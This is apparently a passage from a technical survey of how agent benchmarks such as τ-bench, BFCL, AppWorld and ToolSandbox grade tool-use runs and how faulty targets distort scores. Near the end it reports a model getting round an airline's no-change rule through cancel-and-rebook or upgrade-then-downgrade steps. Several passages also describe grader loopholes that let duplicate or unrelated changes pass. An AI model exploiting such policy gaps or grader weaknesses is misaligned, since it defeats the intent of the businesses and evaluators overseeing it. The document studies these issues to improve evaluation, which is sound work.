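IBM's agent-testing tool still uses strict call matching. According to its documentation, a run succeeds only if the agent makes all required calls in the correct order with the expected parameters and also gives a good summary. In the bank example, the agent would fail for moving the savings first.

An evaluation can keep annotated steps relevant by giving the agent the annotator's history before each step. *Switchcraft* (2026), a system for choosing which model should handle a request, tests most of its models' calls this way. Each test starts from the correct history up to that point, and the model's next calls must match the reference. The agent's database therefore stays consistent with the annotation, but the agent never has to work with an error it caused, such as a wrong balance, and gets no credit for repairing one.

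CTE-Bench measures how much difference the history makes, although its models predict responses to fixed calls and do not choose any actions. Zhang scores the predictions only on calls whose response the edit has changed, under three protocols:

- With "answers revealed", the model sees the correct responses to recent calls before making its next prediction. The four models tested scored between 54.3 and 61.7 percent.
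- With "no feedback", the model sees the calls from before the edit but none of the later ones. Scores fell to between 23.2 and 29.0 percent.
- In "free rollout", the model sees its own earlier predictions in place of the correct responses. Scores were between 24.8 and 33.2 percent.

The choice of protocol affected scores more than the choice of model. The best and worst models were only 7.4 points apart with answers revealed, but every model scored at least 28 points lower in free rollout, without the answers. In free rollout, the first wrong prediction typically came at the second or third call. Some of the advantage of seeing the answers comes from copying. Repeating the last visible response to the same call scored 19.3 percent with answers revealed but only 2.2 percent in free rollout.

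The protocol with revealed answers tests whether a model can predict one step from a correct history, while the free rollout tests whether it can keep track of a changing service unaided. An agent with working tools has a history of its own actions, including any mistakes, but the tools return accurate results for the database those actions have produced. Neither protocol reproduces this situation, so only a run that executes the agent's calls tests whether it can notice a mistake and recover.

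### The Berkeley leaderboard's two checks

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used ranking of how well models use tools. It includes a way to check a call by its syntax tree, a representation of the call's structure that includes the function name and arguments. The leaderboard's multi-turn part instead executes the calls, in 800 conversations that use eight simulated services, such as a file system and a trading account.

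Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the code that grades these conversations. The grader compares two copies of the services, as τ-bench does, but after each of the user's turns instead of once at the end. It applies two checks:

- The state-based check requires the public data in the two copies to be equal.
- The response-based check requires every result returned by the reference calls to appear among the results that the agent has received so far, in any order.

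According to the *BFCL-v3* documentation for EvalScope, a separate tool that runs the benchmark, the state-based check suits writes and the response-based check suits reads. The response-based check matters most for tasks that need no write, which make up 18 percent of WorkBench. On the Berkeley tasks, an agent that never looks up the requested stock price fails because the price is missing from its results.

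Both checks allow extra calls that leave the public state correct. The file system treats its current directory as private data, so an agent can move to the wrong directory without failing until a later call reveals the mistake. The code also contains a check on the order of calls, but the developers have disabled it.

Comparing call results makes the grade depend partly on the annotator's path again. In the bank example, suppose each payment or transfer returns the new balance. The reference calls return $380 and $300, while the agent's return $420 and $300. The final state is correct, but the response-based check fails the agent because $380 never appears. A developer using this check should include only results that every correct path must produce.

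Grading after every turn is also stricter than grading once at the end. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, note that an agent can fail for finishing some work one turn earlier than the reference does. An agent that makes a mistake and fixes it within the same turn can still pass, as *Switchcraft* notes, but one that fixes it in the next turn cannot, because every turn has to pass. An end-of-run check like WorkBench's would accept both agents if their final databases were correct.

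The user's lines in these conversations are also scripted to follow the reference path, so the user cannot answer an unexpected question. An agent that asks for confirmation before placing an order makes no call in that turn, and it fails if the reference makes one. Kovalenko and Redchych found that 322 of the 734 reference turns in the basic category include a destructive action, such as deleting a file or paying for a booking, and that none of these actions follows a confirmation.

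Two other categories deliberately leave out information that the agent should ask for, but the grader skips the turn where it should ask. Liu and Han separately tested whether models knew when to act and when to hold back, using 223 pairs of requests, one complete and one missing information. GPT-5.4 did this best of seven models, yet the official score ranked it sixth on the same incomplete items. A one-line instruction not to ask questions raised its official score by 13.5 to 23.5 points in three categories, with no detectable improvement in its decisions. A cautious model may therefore get a low multi-turn score even if it can do the work.

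Repeated execution seems reliable here. In a small test, Liu and Lu replayed 12 recorded Berkeley runs twice each, and the public state, returned results and verdict matched every time. The problems above come from what the benchmark compares and when, so more careful replay would not remove them.

### When to match the trace instead

Call matching is the practical choice when there is no database to run. The syntax-tree method that Patil and colleagues describe can cover thousands of functions because the grader needs only their definitions and the expected calls. Building a working simulation of each function would take far longer. The text of the call is enough to test whether a model can turn "book a table for four at seven" into a valid call.

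The trace is also better evidence when a task tests how the agent finds something. Banerjee describes a marketing task in which the agent isn't given a campaign's identifier and has to look it up before requesting the campaign's return on investment. Neither step changes the database, so the final state cannot show whether the agent found the identifier or guessed it. The benchmark checks the order of the calls and the identifier the agent used. Liu and Han also use the trace to see whether an agent tried to act when it should have asked, regardless of what the attempt did to the database.

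A trace check can accept more than one sequence of tool calls. Kamiński and colleagues list the effects that a run must produce and the tools that can produce each one. They fix the order of two effects only when one depends on the other. In the bank example, the agent could pay the bill and move the savings in either order. Of their 4,651 requirements for a particular kind of tool call, 15.5 percent allow a choice of two or more tools.

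This flexibility depends on how complete the lists are. Human reviewers agreed with 74 percent of 750 grader verdicts but with about 95 percent of the passes, so most of the grader's errors were false fails. An agent can fail for using a suitable tool that nobody listed. A final-state check avoids that problem when the result is in the database, so it makes sense to use the state to check required changes and the trace to check required or forbidden steps.

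### Mistakes that replay repeats

Replay keeps a target consistent with the current data and tools, but it also repeats any mistake in the reference actions, as in the earlier example of a refund to the wrong card. Finding such mistakes requires a separate check of the target. Liu and Han, for example, found 31 Berkeley items with faulty reference answers by checking manually.

Computing an answer can also hide a decision about what the user meant. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) tests a flight-search agent over several turns. Hoang computes each correct table by replaying saved search results through the company's own filtering tool, instead of writing the table out. Hoang still found three defects in this computed ground truth and had to correct two further rules about what requests meant.

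One of the study's conversations shows why such rules are necessary. A user sets a price limit in points, narrows the results further, and then says that up to 87,499 points is fine. The new limit could apply to the narrowed table or to the table from before the original limit. Hoang chose the earlier table and applied that rule throughout. The filtering tool can compute the correct rows for either reading, but a person has to choose which reading to grade against.

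## Choosing how to state the target

Once someone has decided what a request means, they still have to write it as a target that a program can check. The target has to describe the change the user asked for and limit what else may change. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, borrows terms for these from program specification. The postcondition is what must be true afterwards, and the frame condition is what must stay as it was.

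Benchmarks state their targets in four main forms:

- **Equality of the whole database.** The final state has to be identical to one target state.
- **Assertions on chosen fields.** The final state has to meet a list of conditions, and the grader ignores everything the conditions don't mention.
- **A contract on the state diff.** The author lists the required changes, and any change that isn't on the list fails the run.
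- **Milestones during the run.** Certain calls or database states have to occur along the way, sometimes in a fixed order.

### One calendar task under all four forms

Suppose a calendar contains a budget review on Thursday at 10:00, a dentist appointment on Friday at 9:00 and a supplier call on Friday at 14:00. Each lasts an hour. The user says, "Move the budget review to any free hour on Friday afternoon." If afternoons run from 13:00 to 17:00 and meetings start on the hour, the review can go at 13:00, 15:00 or 16:00. The annotator picks 13:00 for the reference action.

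Three agents attempt the task. The first moves the review to 13:00. The second does the same but also deletes the dentist appointment. The third moves the review to 15:00, which suits the user just as well.

| Form | Target for this task | Review at 13:00 | Review at 13:00, dentist deleted | Review at 15:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | The database after replaying the move to 13:00 | Pass | Fail | **False fail** |
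| Assertions | The review is on Friday at 13:00, 15:00 or 16:00 | Pass | **False pass** | Pass |
| Diff contract | The review's time changes to one of those three, and nothing else changes | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Milestones | The agent looks up Friday's events, and later the review is at one of those three times | Pass | **False pass** | Pass |

The diff contract gets all three right, but only because its author listed every free hour. If the author had copied only 13:00 from the reference action, the contract would wrongly fail the agent that chose 15:00. The same mistake would cause the same error in the assertions and the milestones. Equality can accept only one of the three hours, so it makes this error however careful the author is, unless the task changes.

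### Equality of the whole database

Equality is attractive because nobody has to predict what an agent might do wrong. Li and colleagues grade 507 business tasks this way, and their grader detects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects without a separate rule for each.

This approach requires the task's author to make sure that only one final state is right. For the calendar task, the author could fill the hours at 15:00 and 16:00 with other meetings, or have the user ask for the earliest free hour. Either change makes the grading fair, but it also removes the choice that the original request left to the agent. A benchmark built entirely this way therefore contains few tasks where an agent has to use discretion.

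Another option is to store several target states and pass a run that matches any of them. Three targets would be enough for the budget review. But the number of targets multiplies when a request contains several independent choices. For example, a request to schedule three meetings, each with four acceptable times, needs 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 targets.

A grader that checks for equality must also exclude random values, such as the password-reset codes that Liu and Lu found in AppWorld, or it will fail correct runs.

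### Assertions and the telecom task generator

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, keep τ-bench's equality check as one of five criteria. Each task can use any combination of them:

- the database check from τ-bench;
- status assertions, which are functions that test a condition in the final state, such as whether a phone has service;
- natural-language assertions about the conversation and calls, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue";
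- the check that the agent told the user the required information;
- action matching, which looks for every listed solution call in the trace.

In the benchmark's telecom domain, only status assertions decide whether a run passes. The agent works on the company's customer records, and the simulated customer has 30 tools for inspecting and changing a simulated phone, so both affect the final state. If the customer turned on Wi-Fi while looking for a fault, the phone would no longer match a stored target, but an assertion that the phone has service would still hold.

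Barres and colleagues generate these tasks from atomic subtasks. Each subtask is one fault, defined by three sets of functions. Initialization functions create the fault, solution functions repair it, and assertion functions test whether the repair worked. The solution functions must be tools that the agent or the customer can use, while the other two kinds can be any function of the database.

In one published task, the customer, John Smith, has no service because his phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card is out of place. The task's only assertion is that the service status is "connected".

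| After this call | Airplane mode | SIM card | Does the assertion hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization functions | On | Out of place | No |
| `toggle_airplane_mode()` | Off | Out of place | No |
| `reseat_sim_card()` | Off | In place | Yes |

The generator groups together subtasks that exclude each other or are alternatives to each other. It builds a task by taking at most one subtask from each group and joining their functions. Three groups of two subtasks each would give 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 tasks, because each group contributes one of two faults or none, and a task needs at least one fault. The telecom domain has 15 groups, covering loss of service, faulty mobile data and faulty picture messages. They yield 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues chose 114 with a balanced mix of problem types and numbers of faults, ranging from two to nine faults per task.

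A program checks every composed task by running the initialization functions and then the solution functions. It confirms that all the assertions hold at the end, and that the task remains unsolved until every solution function has run. Let s⁰ be the state after initialization, sʲ the state after the first j of m solution functions, and P the condition that all the assertions hold. The check requires P(sᵐ) = 1 and P(sʲ) = 0 for every j < m. This rules out tasks with a solution that doesn't work, and tasks that an idle agent would pass because the assertions held from the start. In John Smith's case, it also rules out a grader that would pass the agent as soon as airplane mode was off.

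The check tests only the postcondition. John has three phone lines, and the agent has a tool that turns on roaming for any of them. If an agent restored his service and also turned on roaming for another line, the one assertion would still hold and the run would pass.

An agent can even pass an assertion by making an unwanted change. Suppose the calendar task's assertion were "the review overlaps no other event" instead of a list of the free hours. An agent could delete the supplier call, put the review in its place at 14:00, and pass. To prevent this, the grader has to use the initial state to work out which hours are free.

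### AppWorld's checks for unexpected changes

AppWorld combines its assertions with limits on what else the agent may change. Abrich describes the tests for one task, in which the agent has to send Venmo payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests check the agent's answer, which tables have changed, and that the agent hasn't edited or deleted any existing request. They then use the receiver of each new request to match it to an expected share. A similar calendar test, checking that every event other than the review is still there and unaltered, would catch the deleted dentist appointment.

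The reference solution sends three payment requests, but these tests also pass a run that sends one of them twice, so a coworker gets two requests for the same money. The tests miss the duplicate because it is in a table that was supposed to change, it leaves the existing rows alone, and matching by receiver merges it with the original.

To see how common such gaps are, Abrich repeated the last write of the reference solution in 48 AppWorld tasks, made from 16 templates with three variants each. The tests passed 39 of these runs. In 33 of the 39, the repeated call added no write that AppWorld's counters recorded, so there was probably no error to detect. In the other six, which came from two templates, it created a real duplicate, either an extra payment request or the same song twice in a queue. The tests for three other templates rejected the repeat.

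With one more assertion per template, the tests rejected all six duplicates and passed the six correct runs. For the payment task, the added assertion requires exactly one new request for each coworker who still owes money. The amended tests also passed 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had accepted. One of those 13 had started playing unrequested music, which a test that counts queued songs cannot detect.

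The AppWorld tests were much better at checking the requested work. They rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had left out part of the work or changed a value. Abrich designed the edits after reading the tests, so these counts don't estimate how often real agents get a false pass. They are consistent with how people write assertions, since an author who has just described a task has the requested changes in mind but has to imagine the unrequested ones.

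WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, relies only on a page script to catch unrequested changes to a form. The script sets a flag when the agent changes a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag. When Abrich called the grader once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field. In a further test, a modified copy of the grader that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 such runs and accepted 12 correct runs. A frame check therefore needs to use data that survive until grading, such as the saved record.

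Assertions can be too strict as well as too loose. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) manually reviewed the verdicts of the test scripts in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Every pass was correct, but some of the fails were wrong, partly because the scripts were written for a single solution. In one case, the agent had added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the script checked only column C. Using assertions instead of an equality check helps with alternative outcomes only if the test's author thinks of them.

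### A contract on the state diff

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, apply one frame condition to every task. Their benchmark has 224 tasks on working copies of four services: 60 on Google Calendar, 59 on the messaging service Slack, 57 on the project tracker Linear and 48 on the file store Box. Language models drafted most of the tasks, including the conditions for success, and human reviewers then checked and edited them. The agents write code that calls the services, so there is no fixed list of tool calls to compare. The grader takes a snapshot of every table before and after the run and computes three sets of rows:

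- added = T_after \ T_before
- deleted = T_before \ T_after
- modified = {(x, x′) : x.pk = x′.pk and x ≠ x′}

T_before and T_after are the two snapshots of a table, pk is a row's primary key, and A \ B means the rows in A that are not in B. Taken literally, these definitions overlap. Moving the budget review creates a row that wasn't in the old snapshot and removes one that was, so the same change appears in all three sets. A builder can avoid this by first matching rows on their keys and counting a row as added or deleted only if its key is missing from the other snapshot.

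Each assertion about the diff has four fields: the type of change, the table, the conditions that identify the row, and the number of rows that should match. For the calendar task, a contract could look like this:

```
diff_type:       updated
entity:          events
where:           id = 1, start in [Fri 13:00, Fri 15:00, Fri 16:00]
expected_count:  1
ignore:          updated_at
```

Pysklo and colleagues give equality and substring matches as example conditions, so a grader for this task also needs a condition that accepts a list. The last line names fields that may change freely, such as the time of the latest edit.

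The frame condition is what they call a closed-world invariant. Every change in the diff must either match an assertion or affect only ignored fields, and any other change fails the run. Let clean be 1 if a run meets this rule and 0 if it doesn't. For a task with assertions a₁, …, aₖ, where sat(aᵢ) is 1 if assertion i holds,

pass = clean × sat(a₁) × … × sat(aₖ),

score = clean × (sat(a₁) + … + sat(aₖ)).

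An agent that meets three of four assertions without side effects scores 3 out of 4 but doesn't pass. If it also deletes an unrelated event, it scores 0. The expected count would catch AppWorld's duplicate payment request, because the diff would contain four new requests where the contract allows three.

Partial credit can change how two agents compare. In the runs without documentation, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash had nearly equal overall scores, 74.9 and 73.8 percent, but Grok passed 52 percent of the tasks and Gemini passed 67 percent. A user whose request was left half-finished may care more about the pass rate, while a developer looking for progress may prefer the score.

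A contract also has to define what counts as explaining a change. Suppose the agent moves the review to 13:00 and renames it "Meeting". The diff contains one modified row with the right identifier and a permitted time, so a grader that accounts for changes row by row would accept the new name too. To catch the rename, the contract has to list which fields may change as well as which rows.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) works at this finer level. It introduces SABench, a benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks that separates goal conditions from authorized writes. SABench describes each write by its tool, its action, the item it affects, the fields it changes and whether it reaches anyone outside the workspace. Any successful write outside the authorized set counts as collateral damage, except for a few bookkeeping writes that the benchmark always allows. In one example, a user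 asks the agent to cancel one occurrence of a recurring meeting, and the agent does so but then cancels the series as well. The benchmark reports both that the goal condition holds and that the second cancellation is unauthorized.

Because this method lists writes instead of comparing snapshots, it also counts changes that the agent later reverses. If an agent changed the time of the dentist appointment and then changed it back, SABench would record two unauthorized writes. The agent would still pass Agent-Diff's rule, because the diff would be empty or contain only an ignored timestamp.

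SABench treats an ambiguous request differently from one that allows a choice. "Any free hour on Friday afternoon" lets the agent choose, so the target should accept every free hour. But if a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the Q3 plan and there are two such emails, the agent should ask which one. *Task Success Is Not Enough* authorizes no writes in such cases, so forwarding either email before asking is a violation. Listing both emails as acceptable would reward guessing.

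Comparing snapshots has two further limits:

- **The way the data are stored affects the verdict.** An agent could move the review by deleting it and creating a new event on Friday. The calendar would look right to the user, but the diff would contain one deleted and one added row instead of a modified one, and the contract would fail the run. That verdict is fair if the old event held attendees' replies that are now lost. If it held nothing else, it is a false fail.
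- **The diff contains only what the database records.** Pysklo and colleagues treat internal effects such as notifications as irrelevant to their evaluation. SABench, by contrast, includes tasks where an agent moves a meeting and sends unwanted invitations to outside partners. A state diff can catch this only if the simulated service stores outgoing messages in a table.

### Does τ-bench notice unrelated changes?

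In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues require the final database to be identical to the target. They state that an agent passes the Mei Davis task only if the listed return is its only write, which is why the run that also changed her address failed. This contradicts Pysklo and colleagues, who present their closed-world rule as an advance on τ-bench and say that τ-bench checks the target state but "not whether unrelated state was inadvertently modified".

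In fact, equality is a diff contract of the strictest kind. Every run starts from the same initial state s₀, so the state diff determines the final state, and the final state determines the diff. Two final states are therefore equal exactly when their diffs from s₀ are equal:

sₙ = s* if and only if diff(s₀, sₙ) = diff(s₀, s*).

Comparing whole databases thus amounts to a closed-world contract that fixes every value in every changed row. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) likewise describes τ-bench's rule as requiring a final state equivalent to a predefined target, and Abrich cites the rule as an example of a check that could replace separate assertions about side effects.

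The criticism does apply to τ²-bench's telecom domain, where the assertions leave most of the state unchecked, but Pysklo and colleagues were describing the original retail and airline domains. Unlike τ-bench's method, theirs can accept several outcomes, give partial credit and ignore named fields. None of these features depends on the mistaken comparison.

*ToolSandbox* makes nearly the opposite error when it says that agents in τ-bench have to match a single predetermined sequence of actions, with no room to correct mistakes. τ-bench compares databases, not sequences of calls. *ToolSandbox* is correct that τ-bench accepts only one outcome. Anyone comparing benchmarks should read each one's code or scoring rule, because the related-work sections of rival papers are unreliable on this point.

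### Milestones and minefields

*ToolSandbox*, an Apple benchmark with 1,032 test scenarios, saves a snapshot of its databases at every turn of the conversation, so its targets can refer to events before the final state. The targets are written as milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not.

In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The scenario has four milestones:

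1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the tool for sending a message, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message with the right phone number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The grader compares each milestone with each turn and gives the pair a similarity between 0 and 1. It then assigns milestones to turns in the way that produces the highest average similarity while respecting the required order. For m milestones v₁, …, vₘ, with milestone i assigned to snapshot s_f(i), the score is

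score₊ = max over f of (1/m) × [sim(v₁, s_f(1)) + … + sim(vₘ, s_f(m))].

Each column can have its own similarity measure. Phone numbers have to match exactly, while message texts can match partly. The row's similarity is the geometric mean of its columns' similarities. If the phone number is right (1) and the text has a similarity of 0.64, the row gets √(1 × 0.64) = 0.8. If the number is wrong (0), the row gets 0 regardless of the text, so an agent gets no credit for sending the right message to the wrong person.

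The grader scores minefields in the same way and sets the total to zero if any of them matches at all:

score = score₊ × 1 if score₋ = 0, and otherwise 0.

*ToolSandbox* mainly uses minefields for tasks that the agent can't complete. In one task, the agent has no way to find out the current time, and the minefield is a call to the tool that calculates the difference between two times. The agent would have to invent a time to make that call.

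Milestones help a developer see how far a failed run got. In one run, the agent dealt with the phone's settings and found its location but used up its turns before finishing. A check of the final state would record only the failure. Milestones can also test the order of events, while the other three forms can test that order only if the database stores it.

Milestones are weaker on the frame condition. In the calendar task, deleting the dentist appointment matches no milestone and doesn't lower the score. A minefield on the delete tool would catch the deletion, but only if the author thought to add one, and it wouldn't catch an agent that moved the appointment to a different day. *ToolSandbox* also has a guardrail measure that tests whether a chosen database changed between two milestones. It would miss a deletion after the final milestone unless the author added another milestone for the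 end of the conversation.

A test by Sun (2026), which Abrich summarizes, suggests that this gap matters in practice. Sun altered correct final states in harmful ways and ran them through the official graders of τ²-bench, *ToolSandbox* and AppWorld. The graders rejected 100 of the 110 altered states. The ten they missed were all collateral changes in *ToolSandbox*. Sun's AppWorld sample included no collateral changes, so it could not have revealed the duplicate payment requests.

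Milestones that require a particular call can also cause false fails, as can any check of the trace. *ToolSandbox* reduces this risk by giving each domain one search tool that accepts every possible search field, so a test author can predict which tool an agent will use to find a contact. With five overlapping search tools, the author would have to accept all five.

All this takes skilled work. One expert wrote the *ToolSandbox* scenarios, and another tested them by playing the agent. The two then ran at least four rounds of tests with language models. The paper lists the effort of writing milestones as a limitation, especially for required intermediate steps, because whoever writes them must know the tools in detail and revise many times.

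### Mixing the forms

A grader can use different forms for different parts of the database. *EVA-Bench*, for example, checks login records separately. The same approach would fix the calendar task in a grader that already uses equality. The grader would first assert that the review is at 13:00, 15:00 or 16:00. It would then replace the review's time with the same placeholder in both copies of the database and compare everything else exactly. It would pass the agent that chose 15:00 and fail the one that deleted the dentist appointment.

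This is the easiest option for most tasks that allow a small choice, because the author only has to describe the part that may vary. A diff contract becomes more convenient when many parts may vary, or when a developer wants to give credit for partial progress. Assertions alone make sense when most of the state can change for harmless reasons, as on the telecom customer's phone, but the records the agent controls still need a frame check. Milestones are worth the effort mainly when the user or the policy requires a certain order of events, and they can be added to any of the other forms.

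## Checking that the target state is right

A target can be in a suitable form and still be wrong, and an exact comparison will then give the same wrong verdict on every run. In a τ-bench retail task about the order from the Mei Davis example, the reference action exchanged item 8069050545 for itself, although the shop's policy allows exchanges only for a different option of the same product. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited the τ-bench tasks in *SABER* and changed the replacement to item 3609437808, which they identify as the cheapest valid version. Under the original target, an agent that chose this version failed, while one that broke the policy by exchanging the item for itself passed.

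Running the task again does not expose a mistake in the target state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the consistency of an agent's results on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its attempts that pass. An agent that fails every time has a p of 0 and a consistency of 1, the highest possible value, so a wrong target state can make a good agent look incapable and perfectly consistent.

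### The record on the τ-bench tasks

Yao and colleagues checked 40 failed runs, all from one model and one domain, and found that faulty instructions caused four of the failures. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon later reviewed every airline and retail task. They list corrections to the reference actions of 24 of the 50 airline tasks and 18 of the 115 retail tasks. They also found that 31 airline and 53 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. They estimate that, because of the errors, no agent could score above about 70 percent on the airline tasks or 92 percent on the retail tasks.

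HAL, an agent leaderboard run at Princeton, now reports results on two versions of the airline tasks. Its page *τ-bench (airline, original)* has a warning that 24 of the 50 tasks have known issues, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26. Both pages link to *SABER*, so HAL's count of 24 is probably not independent of the same count in that paper.

τ²-bench carried over the original airline and retail tasks with their errors. The official repair came with τ³-bench, which Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, dates to 18 March 2026. It includes more than 75 task fixes. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, says that many came directly from outside audits, especially Amazon's, and from users' contributions, including several from Anthropic. The 2024 code repository still has the old tasks, and according to Future AGI, a company that sells evaluation tools, it now opens with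 a warning that they are not updated.

The audits found several kinds of error. All the examples below come from *SABER* except the last, which is a category on HAL's list.

| Error | Situation | Original target | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | A customer splits a trip into separate bookings to use several certificates | Two bookings name Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson | They name Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson |
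| Breach of policy | A customer complains about a delay but does not want to change or cancel the booking | A $150 certificate | No certificate |
| Missing write | A customer wants to move a trip to later dates and pay with a particular card | No change | The new flights, charged to that card |
| Premature write | A customer's return request ends in a transfer to a human agent | The agent returns three items before the transfer | The transfer only |
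| Only one of several right outcomes | Two pairs of flights qualify as the second cheapest | One pair | Either pair |
| Ambiguous instruction | The customer says "the credit card" but has two on file | One particular card | A more detailed instruction |
| Impossible request | The task refers to dates that have already passed | A change that nobody can make | HAL leaves the task out |

Errors in the target state can cause false passes as well as false fails. An agent that wrongly gives the delayed passenger $150 matches the original target, and an agent that does nothing matches the target with the missing write. Anyone who examines only failed runs will miss both false passes.

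A program could find some of these errors. In three of the 18 retail tasks, the reference action exchanges an item for itself, which a one-line test on the item numbers would detect. A similar test could compare the number of paid bags in each airline reference with the passenger's free allowance. Such tests are worth writing even if the agent's tools don't enforce the same rules, because they only need to run when someone adds or edits a task.

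### Which corrections change a verdict

Eight of the 18 retail corrections do not affect a grader that compares databases, because they only reorder independent writes, change a lookup or remove a calculation. In one task, the customer wants two orders cancelled, and Cuadron and colleagues add the reverse sequence as a second valid path. They say that listing only one sequence penalized agents that used the other. But an agent that cancels the orders in reverse should already pass τ-bench's database comparison. The correction would matter to a grader that matches sequences of calls.

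By contrast, two corrections to retail tasks allow either "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake" as the reason for a cancellation. If the database stores the reason, each choice leaves a different final state, so adding the second target state changes the grade for runs that end in it.

An auditor can also replace a defensible target with a doubtful one. In one airline task, the customer says that someone has already approved a cancellation by phone. The reservation is unchanged in the original target but cancelled in the corrected one, to reflect that approval. If the agent has no record of the approval, a reviewer could reasonably prefer the original target, since any customer could make the same claim. Corrections therefore need a second reviewer as much as the original annotations did.

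### How scores and rankings moved

Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on the original tasks and on their corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. They averaged the scores over three runs and did not use the safeguard for risky writes that is the paper's main subject.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
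| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 went from last place to first. It gained 33.6 points while Qwen gained 9.2, so adding the same number of points to every score would not have corrected the original ranking. Claude also passed GPT-5 on the retail tasks, but by less than one point, which is too little to show which model is better.

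The corrected tasks have fuller instructions as well as new targets, so some of the gain may come from clearer instructions. To isolate the effect of the targets, an evaluator could save each run's final database and grade it against both the old target and the new one.

HAL's highest accuracy is 58.8 percent on the original 50 tasks and 83.1 percent on the 26 it kept. Part of the difference could come from the removed tasks being harder. Removing tasks is quicker than repairing them and avoids introducing new mistakes, but it leaves less evidence. Each task now counts for 3.8 percentage points instead of two.

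Faulty tasks have an even larger effect on measures that require repeated success. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the records of airline runs and concluded that task errors and ambiguities had understated frontier agents' pass^5 by nearly 50 percent. Pass^5 is the chance that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. If an ambiguous instruction lets the simulated customer choose the unlisted card in one attempt, the agent loses credit for all five.

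Target errors also account for more of the failures as agents improve. Suppose an agent fails every task with a faulty target, which is a fraction b of the total, and solves a fraction p of the sound ones. The share of its failures that come from faulty targets is

b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − p)).

A ceiling of 92 percent corresponds to b = 0.08. Faulty targets then cause 18 percent of the failures of an agent that solves 60 percent of the sound tasks, and 63 percent of the failures of an agent that solves 95 percent. An error rate that was tolerable when agents solved about half the tasks can therefore dominate comparisons between current agents. In October 2026, OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, listed Claude Fable 5 as the leader on τ²-bench's airline tasks, with 80.2 percent. That score is comparable with another only if both come from the same version of the tasks.

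### A disputed target: the basic-economy ticket

Sometimes knowledgeable people disagree about which final state is right. The flight-booking failure of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned earlier is such a case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes τ²-bench tasks in which a customer asks to change a basic-economy flight. The airline's policy prohibits modifications to those flights, and the target expects the agent to refuse. Opus 4.5 instead found two ways to give customers what they wanted:

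- It cancelled the reservation and made a new booking for the desired dates, on the grounds that this was not a modification.
- It upgraded the ticket to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flight, which the policy allowed for tickets in that cabin. It could then move the customer back down to the cheaper cabin.

In either case, the final database contains a changed trip where the target contains the original, so the grader fails the run. The grader compares the two states correctly, but whether it is fair to fail the run depends on how one reads the policy.

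On one reading, the agent found a valid solution the annotator had not foreseen. Each step was allowed, and the customer paid the higher fare that comes with the right to change flights. A human agent who knew the rules well might suggest the same thing. Cuadron and colleagues treat both methods as compliant in their notes on other airline tasks. For one task, they say the rule for basic-economy tickets is to upgrade to economy before changing the flight. For another, they say to cancel and rebook when the ticket cannot be modified.

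On the other reading, the agent evaded the policy's purpose. An airline that sells a cheap, unchangeable ticket does not intend customers to change it in two steps. This objection is strongest if the agent downgrades the ticket afterwards, because the customer then has a basic-economy ticket on a different flight, which the rule was meant to prevent. Anthropic describes the behaviour both as genuine helpfulness and as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions.

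Anthropic then reworded the policy to state explicitly that the intent was to prevent any path to a modification, and the model stopped using the loopholes. The earlier failures therefore show that the model would use a gap in an unclear prohibition, not that it was unable to follow a clear one. A company may want to know this before deploying the model.

A task's author has to choose between these readings before grading. If upgrading first is acceptable, the resulting database should be one of the target states. If it isn't, the policy should explicitly prohibit it, and the target can remain a refusal. Tasks can still test whether agents respect a rule's unstated purpose, but the tester should first check that several people agree on that purpose, and should report those tasks separately.

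Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks, including but not limited to the handling of these loopholes:

| Model | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored the same on the original tasks, at about the 70 percent ceiling that Cuadron and colleagues had estimated, but were more than ten points apart on the corrected tasks. Opus 4.1 trailed Sonnet 4.5 by seven points on the original tasks and scored slightly higher than it on the corrected ones. Anthropic advises against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy. A developer has an interest in the result when it corrects a test its own model has failed, so it matters that Anthropic submitted its fixes to the benchmark's maintainers, where others could examine them.

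### Three requirements for a target

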